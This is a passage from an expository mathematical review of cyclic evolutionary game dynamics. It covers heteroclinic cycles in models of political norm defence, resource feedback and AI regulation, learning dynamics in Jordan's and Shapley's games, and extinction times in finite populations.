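| non-punishers | b_P | 0 | −a_P or c_P |
| disruptors | −a_A | b_A | 0 |

If nobody uses the non-punishing strategy, defenders always get higher payoffs than disruptors and take over. But non-punishers can then invade, because they don't lose payoff by defending, and they grow at rate b_P among defenders. The all-defender corner is unstable no matter how large the defenders' head-to-head advantage b_D is, because b_D only helps them when they meet disruptors, and none are left.

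If non-punishers decline among disruptors, at rate a_P, the loop closes. Non-punishers replace defenders, disruptors replace non-punishers, and defenders replace disruptors. By the product condition, the heteroclinic cycle attracts if

a_P a_A a_D > b_P b_A b_D.

In Topaz's example, a_P = 3, b_D = 0.5 and the other rates are 1, so each stay eventually lasts six times as long as the previous stay at the same corner. A period with mostly disruptors lasts about twice as long as the preceding period with mostly non-punishers, because defenders grow slowly among disruptors.

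A larger head-to-head advantage can stop these swings, but it mainly benefits the non-punishers. If b_D is above 3 in this example, the population settles into a mixture. At b_D = 4, it has about 42 percent defenders, 46 percent non-punishers and 12 percent disruptors. At b_D = 10, the shares are 38, 55 and 7 percent. As b_D increases further, the share of disruptors tends to zero, but the share of defenders falls toward one third. When there are fewer disruptors, people lose less by failing to oppose them, so more choose the non-punishing strategy.

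The cycle preserves both defence and disruption only in the sense that each keeps recovering from ever smaller shares of the population. In Topaz's simulations of finite populations, disruptors typically resurge at most twice under imitation alone before one strategy takes over permanently.

### When the public and disruptors coexist

Disruptors can also persist without cycling. Suppose the non-punishing public grows at rate c_P when rare among disruptors, perhaps because disruptors reward it with security, jobs or favourable policies. The public and disruptors can then invade each other. If there are no defenders, the public settles at a share of c_P/(c_P + b_A) and disruptors at b_A/(c_P + b_A). Topaz calls this mixture a coalition, although the model includes no bargaining.

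At the coalition, its members earn c_P b_A/(c_P + b_A), while a rare defender earns (b_D b_A − a_D c_P)/(c_P + b_A). Defenders can therefore invade only if

c_P < b_D b_A/(b_A + a_D).

Below this threshold, every population with all three strategies settles into a mixture of all three. At or above it, defenders disappear and the other two strategies coexist.

The threshold is always lower than b_D, so defenders can disappear even if their advantage among disruptors exceeds that of non-punishers. If every rate other than c_P is 1, the threshold is 0.5. At c_P = 0.7 the population ends up with 41 percent non-punishers, 59 percent disruptors and no defenders. At c_P = 0.3 defenders survive with a share of 8 percent and keep disruptors at 59 percent, compared with 77 percent without defenders.

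Below the threshold, every share settles at a positive level, so the system is permanent. Above it, disruption persists but institutional defence dies out. Disruptors do not repeatedly become the majority in either case, although the shares may oscillate less and less as they approach the final mixture.

### What supports the payoffs in the political model

Topaz cites evidence for both parts of the non-punishing strategy. In experiments in which people chose between hypothetical candidates, candidates lost about 12 percentage points of vote share overall for taking an undemocratic position, but only about 3.5 points in the scenarios most like real elections. In other studies, uncivil televised debate lowered political trust, and extreme protest reduced support for a movement.

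These studies don't show that the people who excuse violations also penalise those who confront the violators. Topaz mentions a partial parallel from an online experiment, in which people who had opted out of a public goods game later chose harsher punishment for the highest contributors than people who had taken part did. The experiment wasn't about politics, and the evidence on confrontation comes mainly from incivility, extreme tactics and violence, rather than from court cases or peaceful criticism.

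The model also assumes, less obviously, that defence lowers a defender's payoff even when there are no disruptors. If only actual confrontations did so, defenders would lose nothing in a population of defenders, so non-punishers would have no advantage there and b_P would be zero. The model therefore needs a constant burden on defenders, such as time spent on vigilance or a lasting reputation for being confrontational. Topaz notes that nobody has tested this assumption directly.

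It is also hard to tell which of the two cases applies. Surveys may show that people vote for norm-breakers despite disapproving of norm-breaking, but not whether non-punishers would spread among disruptors. To find out, researchers would have to follow people over time and estimate how often they switch strategies and why. A leader's defeat and later return to office would not be enough evidence, because many other processes can produce the same pattern.

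### A resource that responds to behaviour

Two strategies can form a heteroclinic cycle if the environment changes with them. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) describe a population that shares a resource. When the resource is abundant, defectors replace cooperators and deplete it. Depletion favours cooperators, who restore the resource, and then defectors spread again. If the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle, they call this an oscillatory tragedy of the commons.

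The state of such a system consists of the share of cooperators x and the condition of the resource n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). The possible states form a square. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, use the common equation

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[(1 + θ)x − 1],

where ε is the speed of the resource's response and θ is the strength of restoration by cooperators relative to depletion by defectors. In their model defection always pays better, so without intervention everyone defects and the resource disappears. They then add a fine φ for defectors that applies when the resource is scarce.

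When the resource is abundant, the advantage of defecting is a against a cooperator and b against a defector. When it is scarce, these advantages are c and d before the fine φ is subtracted. If φ exceeds both c and d, all four corners of the square are saddles.

| Corner | Expansion | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| cooperators, abundant resource | defectors spread at a | resource recovers at εθ |
| defectors, abundant resource | resource declines at ε | cooperators decline at b |
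| defectors, depleted resource | cooperators spread at φ − d | resource declines at ε |
| cooperators, depleted resource | resource recovers at εθ | defectors decline at φ − c |

The rates for the resource appear in both products and cancel. The cycle therefore attracts if

b(φ − c) > a(φ − d),

however quickly the resource responds. Cao and colleagues' stability calculation gives the same condition for the coexistence equilibrium to repel. In one of their examples, a = d = 1.5, b = c = 1 and θ = 0.2, which gives the following outcomes.

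| Fine under scarcity | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below 1.5 | universal defection with a depleted resource is stable |
| 1.5–2.5 | the heteroclinic cycle attracts |
| exactly 2.5 | closed orbits |
| above 2.5 | a steady mixture attracts |

The mixture has 83 percent cooperators regardless of the fine, because only this share keeps the resource constant. A higher fine improves the condition of the resource instead. At φ = 3, for example, n settles at about 0.58.

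If the fine applies when the resource is abundant instead, and it exceeds both a and b, there are two stable outcomes. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, a population that starts with 90 percent cooperators and n = 0.7 reaches full cooperation and an abundant resource, but one that starts with 35 percent cooperators and n = 0.3 still collapses. Fining while the resource is abundant can therefore eliminate defection, but only from favourable starting conditions, whereas fining when it is depleted can preserve both behaviours, with their frequencies swinging ever more widely. Cao and colleagues chose their payoffs for illustration and assumed that fines take effect at once, so the example is not evidence of which fine would work in a real fishery or forest.

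Other models with a changing environment have heteroclinic cycles that do not attract. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (2025), players interact with a limited number of neighbours, and the heteroclinic cycle encloses a family of closed orbits. Cooperation and the resource both keep oscillating, with amplitudes that depend on their starting values.

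True limit cycles are less common in this literature, as *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes. They can arise when imitation is not proportional to payoff differences. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) gives a case in which the coexistence equilibrium and the boundary both repel, so populations settle into a regular oscillation between them. The paper calls both this limit cycle and an attracting heteroclinic cycle an oscillating tragedy of the commons, but only the limit cycle keeps cooperators and the resource above a fixed positive level.

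### Users, developers and regulators of AI

Cycles can also involve several populations, each with its own strategies. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers who make safe or unsafe systems, and regulators who do or do not enforce safety rules. Regulators always save money by neglecting enforcement if nothing rewards it, so Alalawi and colleagues add a reward for catching unsafe developers.

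Suppose all users trust AI. Let y be the share of developers whose systems are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce the rules. Then

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(uz − c_P)
dz/dt = z(1 − z)[g(1 − y) − c_R],

where u is the penalty for an unsafe developer, c_P the extra cost of safety, c_R the cost of enforcement, and g the reward for a catch minus the cost of punishing. If u > c_P and g > c_R, unsafe development leads to enforcement, which leads to safe development. Regulators then have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns.

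These equations produce closed orbits, not the stable limit cycle that Alalawi and colleagues describe. The four corners of the square form a heteroclinic cycle, and the product of the contraction rates equals the product of the expansion rates, with both equal to c_P c_R(u − c_P)(g − c_R). A quantity stays constant along each orbit, as in the optional public goods game, so a disturbance can move the system permanently to wider swings.

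Average growth rates on a closed orbit are zero, so on average a share c_P/u of regulators enforce the rules and a share c_R/g of developers are unsafe. Both shares are one third for the values in Alalawi and colleagues' simulations. A higher penalty for developers therefore reduces average enforcement but not average unsafe development. A higher reward for regulators or cheaper enforcement would make unsafe development less common. When a third of developers are unsafe, users gain on average from adopting AI as long as an unsafe system harms them by less than twice the benefit of a safe one. Users can therefore keep trusting AI while developers alternate between safe and unsafe development.

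Users can end the cycle if they adopt AI only when regulators have a good reputation. Regulators who neglect enforcement then lose the funding b_R that adoption brings them. A state with trust, enforcement and safe development is stable if b_R > c_R and u > c_P. In the simulations b_R is 4, so this state is stable when the enforcement cost c_R is 0.5 but not when it is 5. Even when c_R is low, regulation can disappear if too few users trust AI at the start, because funding is then too low. The model assumes that users know which regulators are effective. Alalawi and colleagues do not estimate the payoffs from data, and they call for tests of the model's predictions.

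Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model repeated dealings between users and AI developers and define trust as checking less often. Users can always adopt AI, never adopt it, or follow one of three rules that respond to the developer's past behaviour. In simulations of the replicator equation where a safe system is worth 4 to users, developers become safe if the cost of checking is low, and most users follow a rule to stop adopting after repeated unsafe behaviour. At a checking cost of 0.5, safe development makes users less vigilant, unsafe developers exploit this, and vigilant users then spread again. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, unsafe development takes over and adoption collapses.

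Bashir and colleagues do not establish whether the oscillations at the intermediate cost are a limit cycle or an approach to a heteroclinic cycle. Either way, the oscillations may be vulnerable to large disturbances, because a state in which nobody adopts AI and all developers are unsafe is also stable whenever unsafe AI does users more harm than good, as it does in these simulations.

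## Mathematical analysis of several learning agents

The replicator equation can also describe a few individuals who play one another repeatedly and each adjust the probabilities of their own actions. Each saddle of a heteroclinic cycle is then a combination of pure actions, one per player, and along each path between saddles a single player changes action.

### How the replicator equation describes learning

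Suppose a player keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of every action s by e^(ηuₛ), where uₛ is the payoff that s would have earned in that round and η is a small learning rate. This is the multiplicative weights algorithm. It changes the probability of s from xₛ to

xₛe^(ηuₛ) / Σᵣ xᵣe^(ηuᵣ) ≈ xₛ + ηxₛ(uₛ − ū),

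where ū is the player's average payoff. If rounds become more frequent and η shrinks in proportion, the probabilities follow dxₛ/dt = xₛ(uₛ − ū), which is the replicator equation. Each player has a separate equation, in which the payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities.

If wₛ is the total payoff that action s would have earned so far, the weights are e^(wₛ) and the probabilities are

xₛ = e^(wₛ) / Σᵣ e^(wᵣ).

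With two actions, a lead of 5 in accumulated payoff gives the leading action a probability of 99.3 percent. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) treats this rule as one of a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. Players using these rules maximise their accumulated payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions, and different penalties produce different rules.

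Under these rules, a player who starts with equal probabilities on n actions never falls more than ln n behind the total payoff of the best single action, even if play never settles. This holds because ln Σᵣ e^(wᵣ) grows at exactly the rate ū. The shortfall per unit of time, called average regret, therefore tends to zero.

### Why no mixture attracts

In a single population playing rock-paper-scissors, the coexistence equilibrium attracts nearby starting points if the gains from winning are large enough, but this cannot happen with several separate learners. For each learner, the logarithm of the ratio xₛ/xᵣ between the probabilities of two strategies changes at rate uₛ − uᵣ, the difference in their payoffs, which depends only on what the other players do. A set of starting points therefore keeps its volume in these logarithmic coordinates in every game, zero-sum or not. Biggar and Papadimitriou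 (2025) point out in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that no set away from the boundary can therefore attract all the starting points around it, since that would shrink their volume.

Permanence would require such a set, so these systems are never permanent. Peixe's model with several groups can be permanent because members of the same group also meet one another. For separate learners, orbits can still keep every probability above a positive minimum that depends on the starting point, as in zero-sum games, or they can approach the boundary.

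### Jordan's three-player game

Jordan introduced a simple example in *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1993). Players A, B and C each choose heads or tails. A wants to differ from C, B wants to differ from A, and C wants to differ from B. Suppose a player who succeeds earns 1 and a player who fails earns nothing. Six of the eight combinations then form a loop:

| A | B | C | Player who fails | Profitable switch |
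|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | tails | B, who matches A | B to tails |
| heads | tails | tails | C, who matches B | C to heads |
| heads | tails | heads | A, who matches C | A to tails |
| tails | tails | heads | B, who matches A | B to heads |
| tails | heads | heads | C, who matches B | C to tails |
| tails | heads | tails | A, who matches C | A to heads |

The last switch leads back to the first row. In the other two combinations, all three players make the same choice and fail, and if any of them switches, they enter the loop. An even number of players in a circle could alternate heads and tails and all succeed, but three players cannot.

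The only Nash equilibrium is for all three players to choose heads with probability ½. The linear approximation there has eigenvalues −½ and ¼ ± 0.43i. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which all players have the same probability of heads, so players who start with exactly equal probabilities converge to the equilibrium. Other small deviations spiral outwards.

Near the loop, each stay is about as long as the previous two combined. In the third row, for example, A is about to switch to tails. Heads was the better choice for A during the two previous stays, and its lead over tails grew at rate 1. Now tails is better, and that lead shrinks at the same rate. If two successive stays last 10 time units each, the next five last about 20, 30, 50, 80 and 130. The ratio of successive stays approaches the golden ratio, 1.618, so the stay at any one combination lengthens by a factor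 of about 18 per circuit.

### Payoffs on the loop and at the Nash equilibrium

Two players succeed at every combination on the loop, so the total payoff is 2, compared with 1.5 at the Nash equilibrium. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011) that this difference can be arbitrarily large. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe their version, in which a player who succeeds earns 1 with heads and p with tails. At each combination on the loop, one player earns p, another earns 1 and the third earns nothing.

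At the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/(p + 1) and earns only p/(p + 1). When tails is worth much more than heads, everyone chooses tails most of the time, so the players usually match and fail.

| Value of success with tails, p | Total payoff at the Nash equilibrium | Total payoff on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 9 |
| 99 | 2.97 | 100 |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that for p > 7, play approaches the loop from every starting point at which all actions have positive probability, except when all three players start with equal probabilities. Cycling then gives the players a much higher total payoff than the Nash equilibrium would. Their individual payoffs may differ greatly, because one player earns nothing during each stay and the stays keep lengthening.

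Even so, no player's long-run average falls below the Nash payoff. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of p/(p + 1) by choosing heads with probability p/(p + 1), whatever the others do. Learners whose average regret vanishes must average at least this much in the long run. Czechowski and Piliouras use the same argument to prove that, in a class of two-action games on a circle, the learners' total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The argument does not extend to games in which every Nash equilibrium gives players more than they can guarantee themselves.

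### Shapley's game

Shapley had already found a two-player example in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). He studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, recount that researchers had hoped this rule would explain why players reach Nash equilibria. Robinson had proved that average play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but Shapley showed that it does not always converge in other games.

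His example resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie is worse than a loss. In one numerical version, a win is worth 2, a loss 1 and a tie 0. The following loop lists the first player's action first:

(rock, paper) → (scissors, paper) → (scissors, rock) → (paper, rock) → (paper, scissors) → (rock, scissors) → (rock, paper).

At each step, the loser switches to the action that beats the winner's. The winner already has the best possible payoff, and the loser's only other option is a tie, which is worse than losing. If the players tie, either one gains by switching to any other action, and any such switch leads into the loop.

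Shapley's result depends only on the order of the payoffs, but their sizes affect how quickly the stays lengthen. For payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, each stay near the loop is about twice the previous one plus the sum of the two before that, so the ratio of successive stays approaches 2.55. The players earn a total of 3 on the loop, compared with 2 at the Nash equilibrium, where both choose all three actions equally often.

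### Two-person rock-paper-scissors

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors a tie is better than a loss, so a losing player can gain by switching to an action that wins or ties. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016), in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game*, analyse a version in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie ε₁ to the first player and ε₂ to the second, with both values between −1 and 1. Each of the nine combinations of actions allows two profitable switches, so the combinations form a heteroclinic network. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro examine five of its cycles, assuming that ε₁ + ε₂ is not zero.

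| Cycle | Combinations | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| players take turns to win | six | attracts almost all nearby starting points if ε₁ + ε₂ < 0, and is completely unstable if ε₁ + ε₂ > 0 |
| one player alternates between wins and ties, and the other never wins (two versions) | six | attracts a small set of nearby starting points for some payoffs with ε₁ + ε₂ > 0 |
| one player switches first to a tie and then to a win (two versions) | nine | completely unstable |

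The first cycle is the same loop as in Shapley's game. To see why the sum ε₁ + ε₂ determines its stability, we can add the proportional growth rates of all six probabilities. Wins and losses cancel, which leaves

d ln(x₁x₂x₃y₁y₂y₃)/dt = (ε₁ + ε₂)(1 − 3τ),

where the x's and y's are the two players' probabilities and τ is the current probability of a tie. Near the win–loss loop ties are rare, so the product shrinks if ε₁ + ε₂ is negative and grows if it is positive. If a tie is worth −0.5 to both players, for example, the loop attracts and each stay is eventually about 1.22 times as long as the previous one.

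A cycle in which one player never wins can attract only if that player values ties highly. If ε₁ = 0, the cycle in which the second player never wins can attract only if ε₂ exceeds 0.8, and for ε₂ between 0 and 0.8, none of the five cycles has even this weak form of stability.

Garrido-da-Silva and Castro compare the win–loss cycle to the petrol market in Toronto, where a major firm and an independent one took turns setting the highest price. They do not estimate the firms' payoffs, so the comparison is only a suggestion of where the model might apply.

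### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

We can describe all these games with a preference graph. Its nodes are the combinations of pure actions, and its arrows are changes by one player that do not lower that player's payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. If it has only one node, that node is a pure Nash equilibrium in which any player who switched alone would do worse.

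The loops of six strategy combinations in Jordan's and Shapley's games are sink equilibria. In ordinary two-person rock-paper-scissors, the sink equilibrium contains all nine combinations, because players can get from any combination to any other through profitable switches.

Biggar and Shames show that Shapley's game is the smallest two-player game with neither a pure Nash equilibrium nor a loop of four action combinations. Jordan's game is the smallest such game with any number of players. Loops of four are special because they involve only two players, each with two actions, as in Matching Pennies. Any such two-by-two game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, so play follows closed orbits instead of approaching the edges.

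In 2019 Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed that sink equilibria might approximate the attractors of the replicator equation. An attractor here is a set that all nearby starting points approach together, including those on the boundary. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, but this does not show which sink equilibria are themselves attractors.

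### A test for stable cycles

In February 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou published a general test for the stability of cycles in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. The test uses a vector w that contains the accumulated payoffs of all actions of all players. Near a combination c, these payoffs grow at constant rates u(c). If the next change is from action s to action r, it occurs when r has made up its deficit, after a time

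T = (wₛ − wᵣ)/(uᵣ(c) − uₛ(c)).

This time is a linear function of w, and so is the new vector w + u(c)T. Each switch therefore corresponds to a matrix, and multiplying the matrices for one circuit gives a matrix M that converts the accumulated payoffs at the start of the circuit into those at the end. Over many circuits, the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue determines the relative sizes of the accumulated payoffs, and therefore the relative lengths of the stays.

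The order of play is stable if two conditions hold:

- M has a real eigenvalue greater than 1 that is larger in size than all the others and has only one independent eigenvector.
- Play that starts from this eigenvector visits the combinations in the required order, with a positive stay at each.

Conversely, every stable order satisfies these conditions, except that some stays may have zero length in borderline cases. In Jordan's game with p = 1, stays lengthen per circuit by a factor equal to the largest eigenvalue, which is the sixth power of the golden ratio, about 17.9.

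The test takes polynomial time in the size of the game and the length of the order, which may visit the same combination more than once. Finding a stable order may be much harder. The problem is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no one knows whether it can also find one quickly.

The matrix calculation is exact under the best response rule. The paper proves that an order of play is stable under this rule if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation. When accumulated payoffs are large, a replicator learner almost always uses the leading action except around a switch, where the probability of the new action follows an S-shaped curve. The learner starts using the new action slightly early and stops using the old one slightly late, and these two errors cancel. The total difference between the two rules over one circuit therefore tends to zero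 as the accumulated payoffs grow.

The paper's third result depends only on the preference graph. If a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle of more than four combinations, with one arrow out of each, the cycle is an attractor. Players near the cycle have no profitable switch except the next one along it, and the proof shows that their stays near each combination grow without limit. If the cycle has four combinations, the attractor is the whole square of mixtures rather than just its edges. The theorem applies to Jordan's game for every positive p, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues required p > 7. However, their result covers almost all starting points, while the theorem guarantees attraction only from nearby ones.

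Some stable cycles are not sink equilibria. The win–loss cycle in two-person rock-paper-scissors is stable when ε₁ + ε₂ is negative, although arrows lead from it to ties. Biggar and Shames also cite a game with nine actions per player that Foster and Young studied in 1998. All its sink equilibria are single combinations, yet fictitious play approaches a loop of 18 combinations from some starting points.

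### When preferences do not determine stability

A sink equilibrium with several arrows out of the same combination does not necessarily attract. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and each earns 1 if the number of 1s is odd and nothing if it is even. If everyone chooses 0, any one player gains by switching to 1, but after that nobody gains by switching. So no sequence of profitable switches leads from all-0 to all-1.

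Learners can nevertheless get from one to the other by adjusting their probabilities together. If all three choose 1 with the same small probability v, the replicator equation gives

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(2v − 1)².

This rate is positive between 0 and 1 except at v = ½. The players approach v = ½, and a tiny disturbance can then send them on towards all-1. Biggar and Papadimitriou include this game in a larger one, where all-0 and all-1 belong to different sink equilibria. Any attractor that contains the sink equilibrium of all-0 must also contain that of all-1, which disproves the conjecture that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium.

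Abbadi and colleagues built a smaller example, with three players who have two actions each. We can picture the eight combinations of actions as the corners of a cube. Seven of them form a sink equilibrium, and the mixtures that use only these seven make up three faces of the cube. Near the centre of one face, the third player gains by moving off it into the interior, and does so before the other two players can reach another of the three faces. The three faces together are therefore unstable, even though no player gains by switching alone from one of the seven combinations to the eighth.

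The preference graph does not contain enough information to predict this, because its arrows show only which payoffs are larger at the corners. Suppose the third player gains 1 by moving off the face at three of its corners and loses 1 at the fourth. At the centre, where the other two players choose each of their actions half the time, the average gain is 0.5. If the loss at the fourth corner were 5, the average would be −0.5, but the arrows would be the same. The theorem about simple cycles still holds because these cycles consist only of edges, along which one player changes action while the others use pure actions.

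Preferences are also sufficient if we allow each player only some of their actions and no arrow leads out of the resulting set of combinations. The mixtures of those actions then attract nearby play. For other sets, Abbadi and colleagues give a condition that uses the sizes of payoffs. For each pair of combinations, one inside the set and one outside it, they add up what each player would gain by switching alone from the inside combination to their action in the outside one. If this sum is never positive and no arrow leaves the set, the set attracts nearby play under the replicator equation.

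Jordan's loop satisfies this condition when heads and tails are equally valuable (p = 1). For other values of p, the sum is positive for some pairs of combinations, but the loop still attracts because it is a simple sink cycle, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Abbadi and colleagues also give four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff, yet play approaches different faces of the cube.

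### Chaos in learned rock-paper-scissors

Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that small differences between starting points grow rapidly. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) showed this in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* by numerically simulating two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. In the zero-sum version, where ε₁ + ε₂ = 0, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaotic motion.

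In this version, the product of the six probabilities stays constant, as in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with a single population. So the chaos does not drive any action's probability towards zero, unlike the irregular cycling in Chawanya's five-strategy game.

Czechowski and Piliouras identify games in which this kind of chaos cannot occur. In these games, each player has two actions, and each player's payoffs depend on the choices of at most one other player. For any number of players, if play stays away from the boundary, it approaches an equilibrium, a periodic orbit or a set of equilibria joined by paths. Jordan's game belongs to this class.

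They contrast these games with a chaotic system of three players with two actions each. But in that system, each player's payoffs also depend on its own action probabilities, so it is better understood as a model of three populations whose members also meet others from their own population.

### Variety over time

For learners, diversity means variation in each player's actions over time rather than the coexistence of many types. Near a loop, each player plays one action almost exclusively at any moment and switches to another after longer and longer intervals. In Jordan's game, every combination on the loop includes both heads and tails, but only because different players are playing them.

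A learner can also return to an action after giving it up completely, whereas a population that only imitates cannot recover a lost strategy. The multiplicative weights rule updates the weight of every action, including those the player did not choose. Under some other rules in the follow-the-regularized-leader family, an action's probability can reach exactly zero, but the player still tracks what the action would have earned and can return to it later.

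This requires players to know what their unused actions would have earned. If they observe only the payoffs of actions they take, they have to keep experimenting. A player who chooses an action with probability 10⁻¹² will almost certainly never try it in a million rounds, and so will learn nothing about its payoff, even if it has become the best choice.

Players can also prevent such low probabilities by giving less weight to old payoffs. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and accumulated payoffs decay at a rate of 10 percent per unit of time. In the long run, the accumulated payoffs of any two actions then differ by at most 10. With two actions, each probability eventually stays above 0.004 percent, so the system is permanent.

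## Stochastic models and simulations of finite, well-mixed populations

In a population of N players, the smallest positive share is 1/N. If the replicator equation takes a strategy's share below this level, less than one player would be using it. Once the last player using a strategy switches or dies, imitation alone cannot bring it back. In the earlier example, with losses of 2 and gains of 1, the first three lows were 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁴. A strategy might just survive the first low in a population of a million, but surviving the second would require a trillion players, and the third a trillion trillion.

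Chance affects a finite population long before any strategy is close to extinction. Models usually let one randomly chosen player switch strategies at a time, so even a population that starts exactly at the coexistence equilibrium moves away from it. How long the population keeps all its strategies depends on whether the payoffs amplify or reduce these small departures.

### How survival time depends on population size

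Let V be the average squared distance from the coexistence equilibrium, on a scale that makes nearby orbits circular. Close to the equilibrium,

dV/dt = 2λV + c/N.

Here λ is the rate at which a small departure grows under the replicator equation. If all losses are a and all gains are b, λ = (a − b)/6. The second term comes from chance. In one unit of time about N players make a decision, and each decision moves the shares by about 1/N. The squares of these independent steps add up to N × 1/N² = 1/N. The constant c depends on the rule players use to switch strategies.

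If the heteroclinic cycle attracts, λ is positive. Starting from zero, V reaches a fixed size R² after a time of about

ln(2λR²N/c)/(2λ),

which grows like ln N. The population then swings along the boundary, where the lows fall exponentially over time and reach 1/N after a further time of order ln N. The total time to the first loss therefore also grows like ln N.

In a game with closed orbits, λ is zero and V = ct/N. The population wanders outwards from one orbit to the next and takes a time proportional to N to get near the boundary.

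If the mixture attracts, λ is negative and V levels off at c/(2|λ|N). The population spends most of its time close to the equilibrium, and the probability of its being at distance R contains the factor e^(−2|λ|R²N/c). The average time to reach distance R is roughly proportional to the inverse of this factor, so it grows exponentially with N.

Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, derives a formula for the average time a population starting at the equilibrium takes to swing by a given amount. For a swing of 23 percentage points to either side, when a win adds 1 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1.5, the formula gives about 17 time units for 1,000 players and 45 for 100,000. If a loss subtracts only 0.5, it gives about 15,000 time units for 1,000 players and 150 million for 2,000.

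### Which extinction time each source means

In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) studied zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the case with closed orbits. They treated the outward wandering as diffusion and estimated that the first strategy disappears after an average of about 0.62N time units, where each player interacts about once per unit. One of the two remaining strategies soon eliminates the other. In their simulations with 100, 200 and 500 players, the probability of extinction depended only on the elapsed time divided by N.

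Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, also measured the time until the first strategy went extinct, but they counted single updates. In the zero-sum game, extinction took 0.54N² updates, or 0.54N generations of N updates each, under all three switching rules they simulated. When the payoff was 1 for a win and −0.8 for a loss, the time grew exponentially with N.

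Their result for an attracting cycle seems to conflict with a time that grows like ln N generations. For losses of 1.2, they propose a formula whose main term grows like N² updates, or N generations. They prefer it to one that tends to zero because a population at the equilibrium needs at least N/3 updates to lose a strategy. But a time of ln N generations, or N ln N updates, also meets this requirement. Their approximate theory does not support the N² term for large N either. It predicts a time proportional to N updates because it assumes a constant outward speed, which leaves out the slow start near the equilibrium.

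Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, give a time of order N for a different model and a different event, the extinction of two of the three species. In their model, a winner either replaces the loser with a copy of itself, at rate z, or removes it and leaves an empty site, at rate p. Any species can reproduce into empty sites. Near a single-species state, the next species in the cycle grows at rate z and the previous one declines at rate p + z, so the heteroclinic cycle is attracting if p is positive.

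If z is zero, a time of order N is plausible for this second loss. A rare invader can spread only into the empty sites it creates, and the resident species fills most of them. The invader's share x grows at about px², so a single invader needs a time of order N to become common, even if the first species went extinct much earlier. If z is positive, the invader grows exponentially and this delay disappears. The review nevertheless gives order N for both cases, without citing a source.

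In the table, times are in generations or in units proportional to them, and a dash means that the source gives no comparable figure.

| Source | Event | Heteroclinic cycle attracts | Closed orbits | Mixture attracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach and colleagues | first loss | – | 0.62N | – |
| Schütt and Claussen | first loss | order N (proposed fit) | 0.54N | exponential in N |
| Mobilia | swing of a fixed size | ln N | – | exponential in N |
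| Szolnoki and colleagues | second loss | order N | order N | – |

Topaz cites a 2010 review by Frey for all three patterns, including ln N when the heteroclinic cycle attracts.

### A critical population size

An attracting mixture protects strategies only if the population is large enough. Topaz recounts a 2008 result by Claussen and Traulsen that, in some cyclic games, small populations drift towards the boundary on average even though the mixture attracts under the replicator equation. Above a critical size, which depends on the payoffs and the switching rule, the average drift is inwards.

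The product of the three shares shows how this happens. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss costs s. Under the local update rule, a randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another and copies that player's strategy with probability

½ + ½w × (difference in payoffs)/(largest possible difference),

where w measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Players thus sometimes copy a strategy that earns less. Over one generation, the product changes on average at the proportional rate

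½κ(1 − s)Q − 3/N,

where Q is the sum of the three squared differences between shares and κ = w/(1 + s). The first term is the effect of payoffs, as in the replicator equation. The second is the effect of chance. If one player switches from rock to paper or from paper to rock with equal probability, the average of x₁x₂ falls by 1/N².

At the equilibrium Q is zero, so a finite population always drifts outwards there. Further out, payoffs can pull it back if N is large enough. Averaging the change in the product equally over all possible mixtures gives a critical population size of 21/[κ(1 − s)]. For s = 0.8, this is about 380 players when w = 0.5 and about 3,800 when w = 0.05. Even above the critical size, a population that only imitates eventually loses strategies, though this may take exponentially long.

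### Which strategy survives

Which strategy survives in a rock-paper-scissors game depends mainly on which one disappears first, because the winner is usually the strategy that the lost one used to displace. If paper disappears, for example, nothing is left to displace rock, and rock eliminates scissors.

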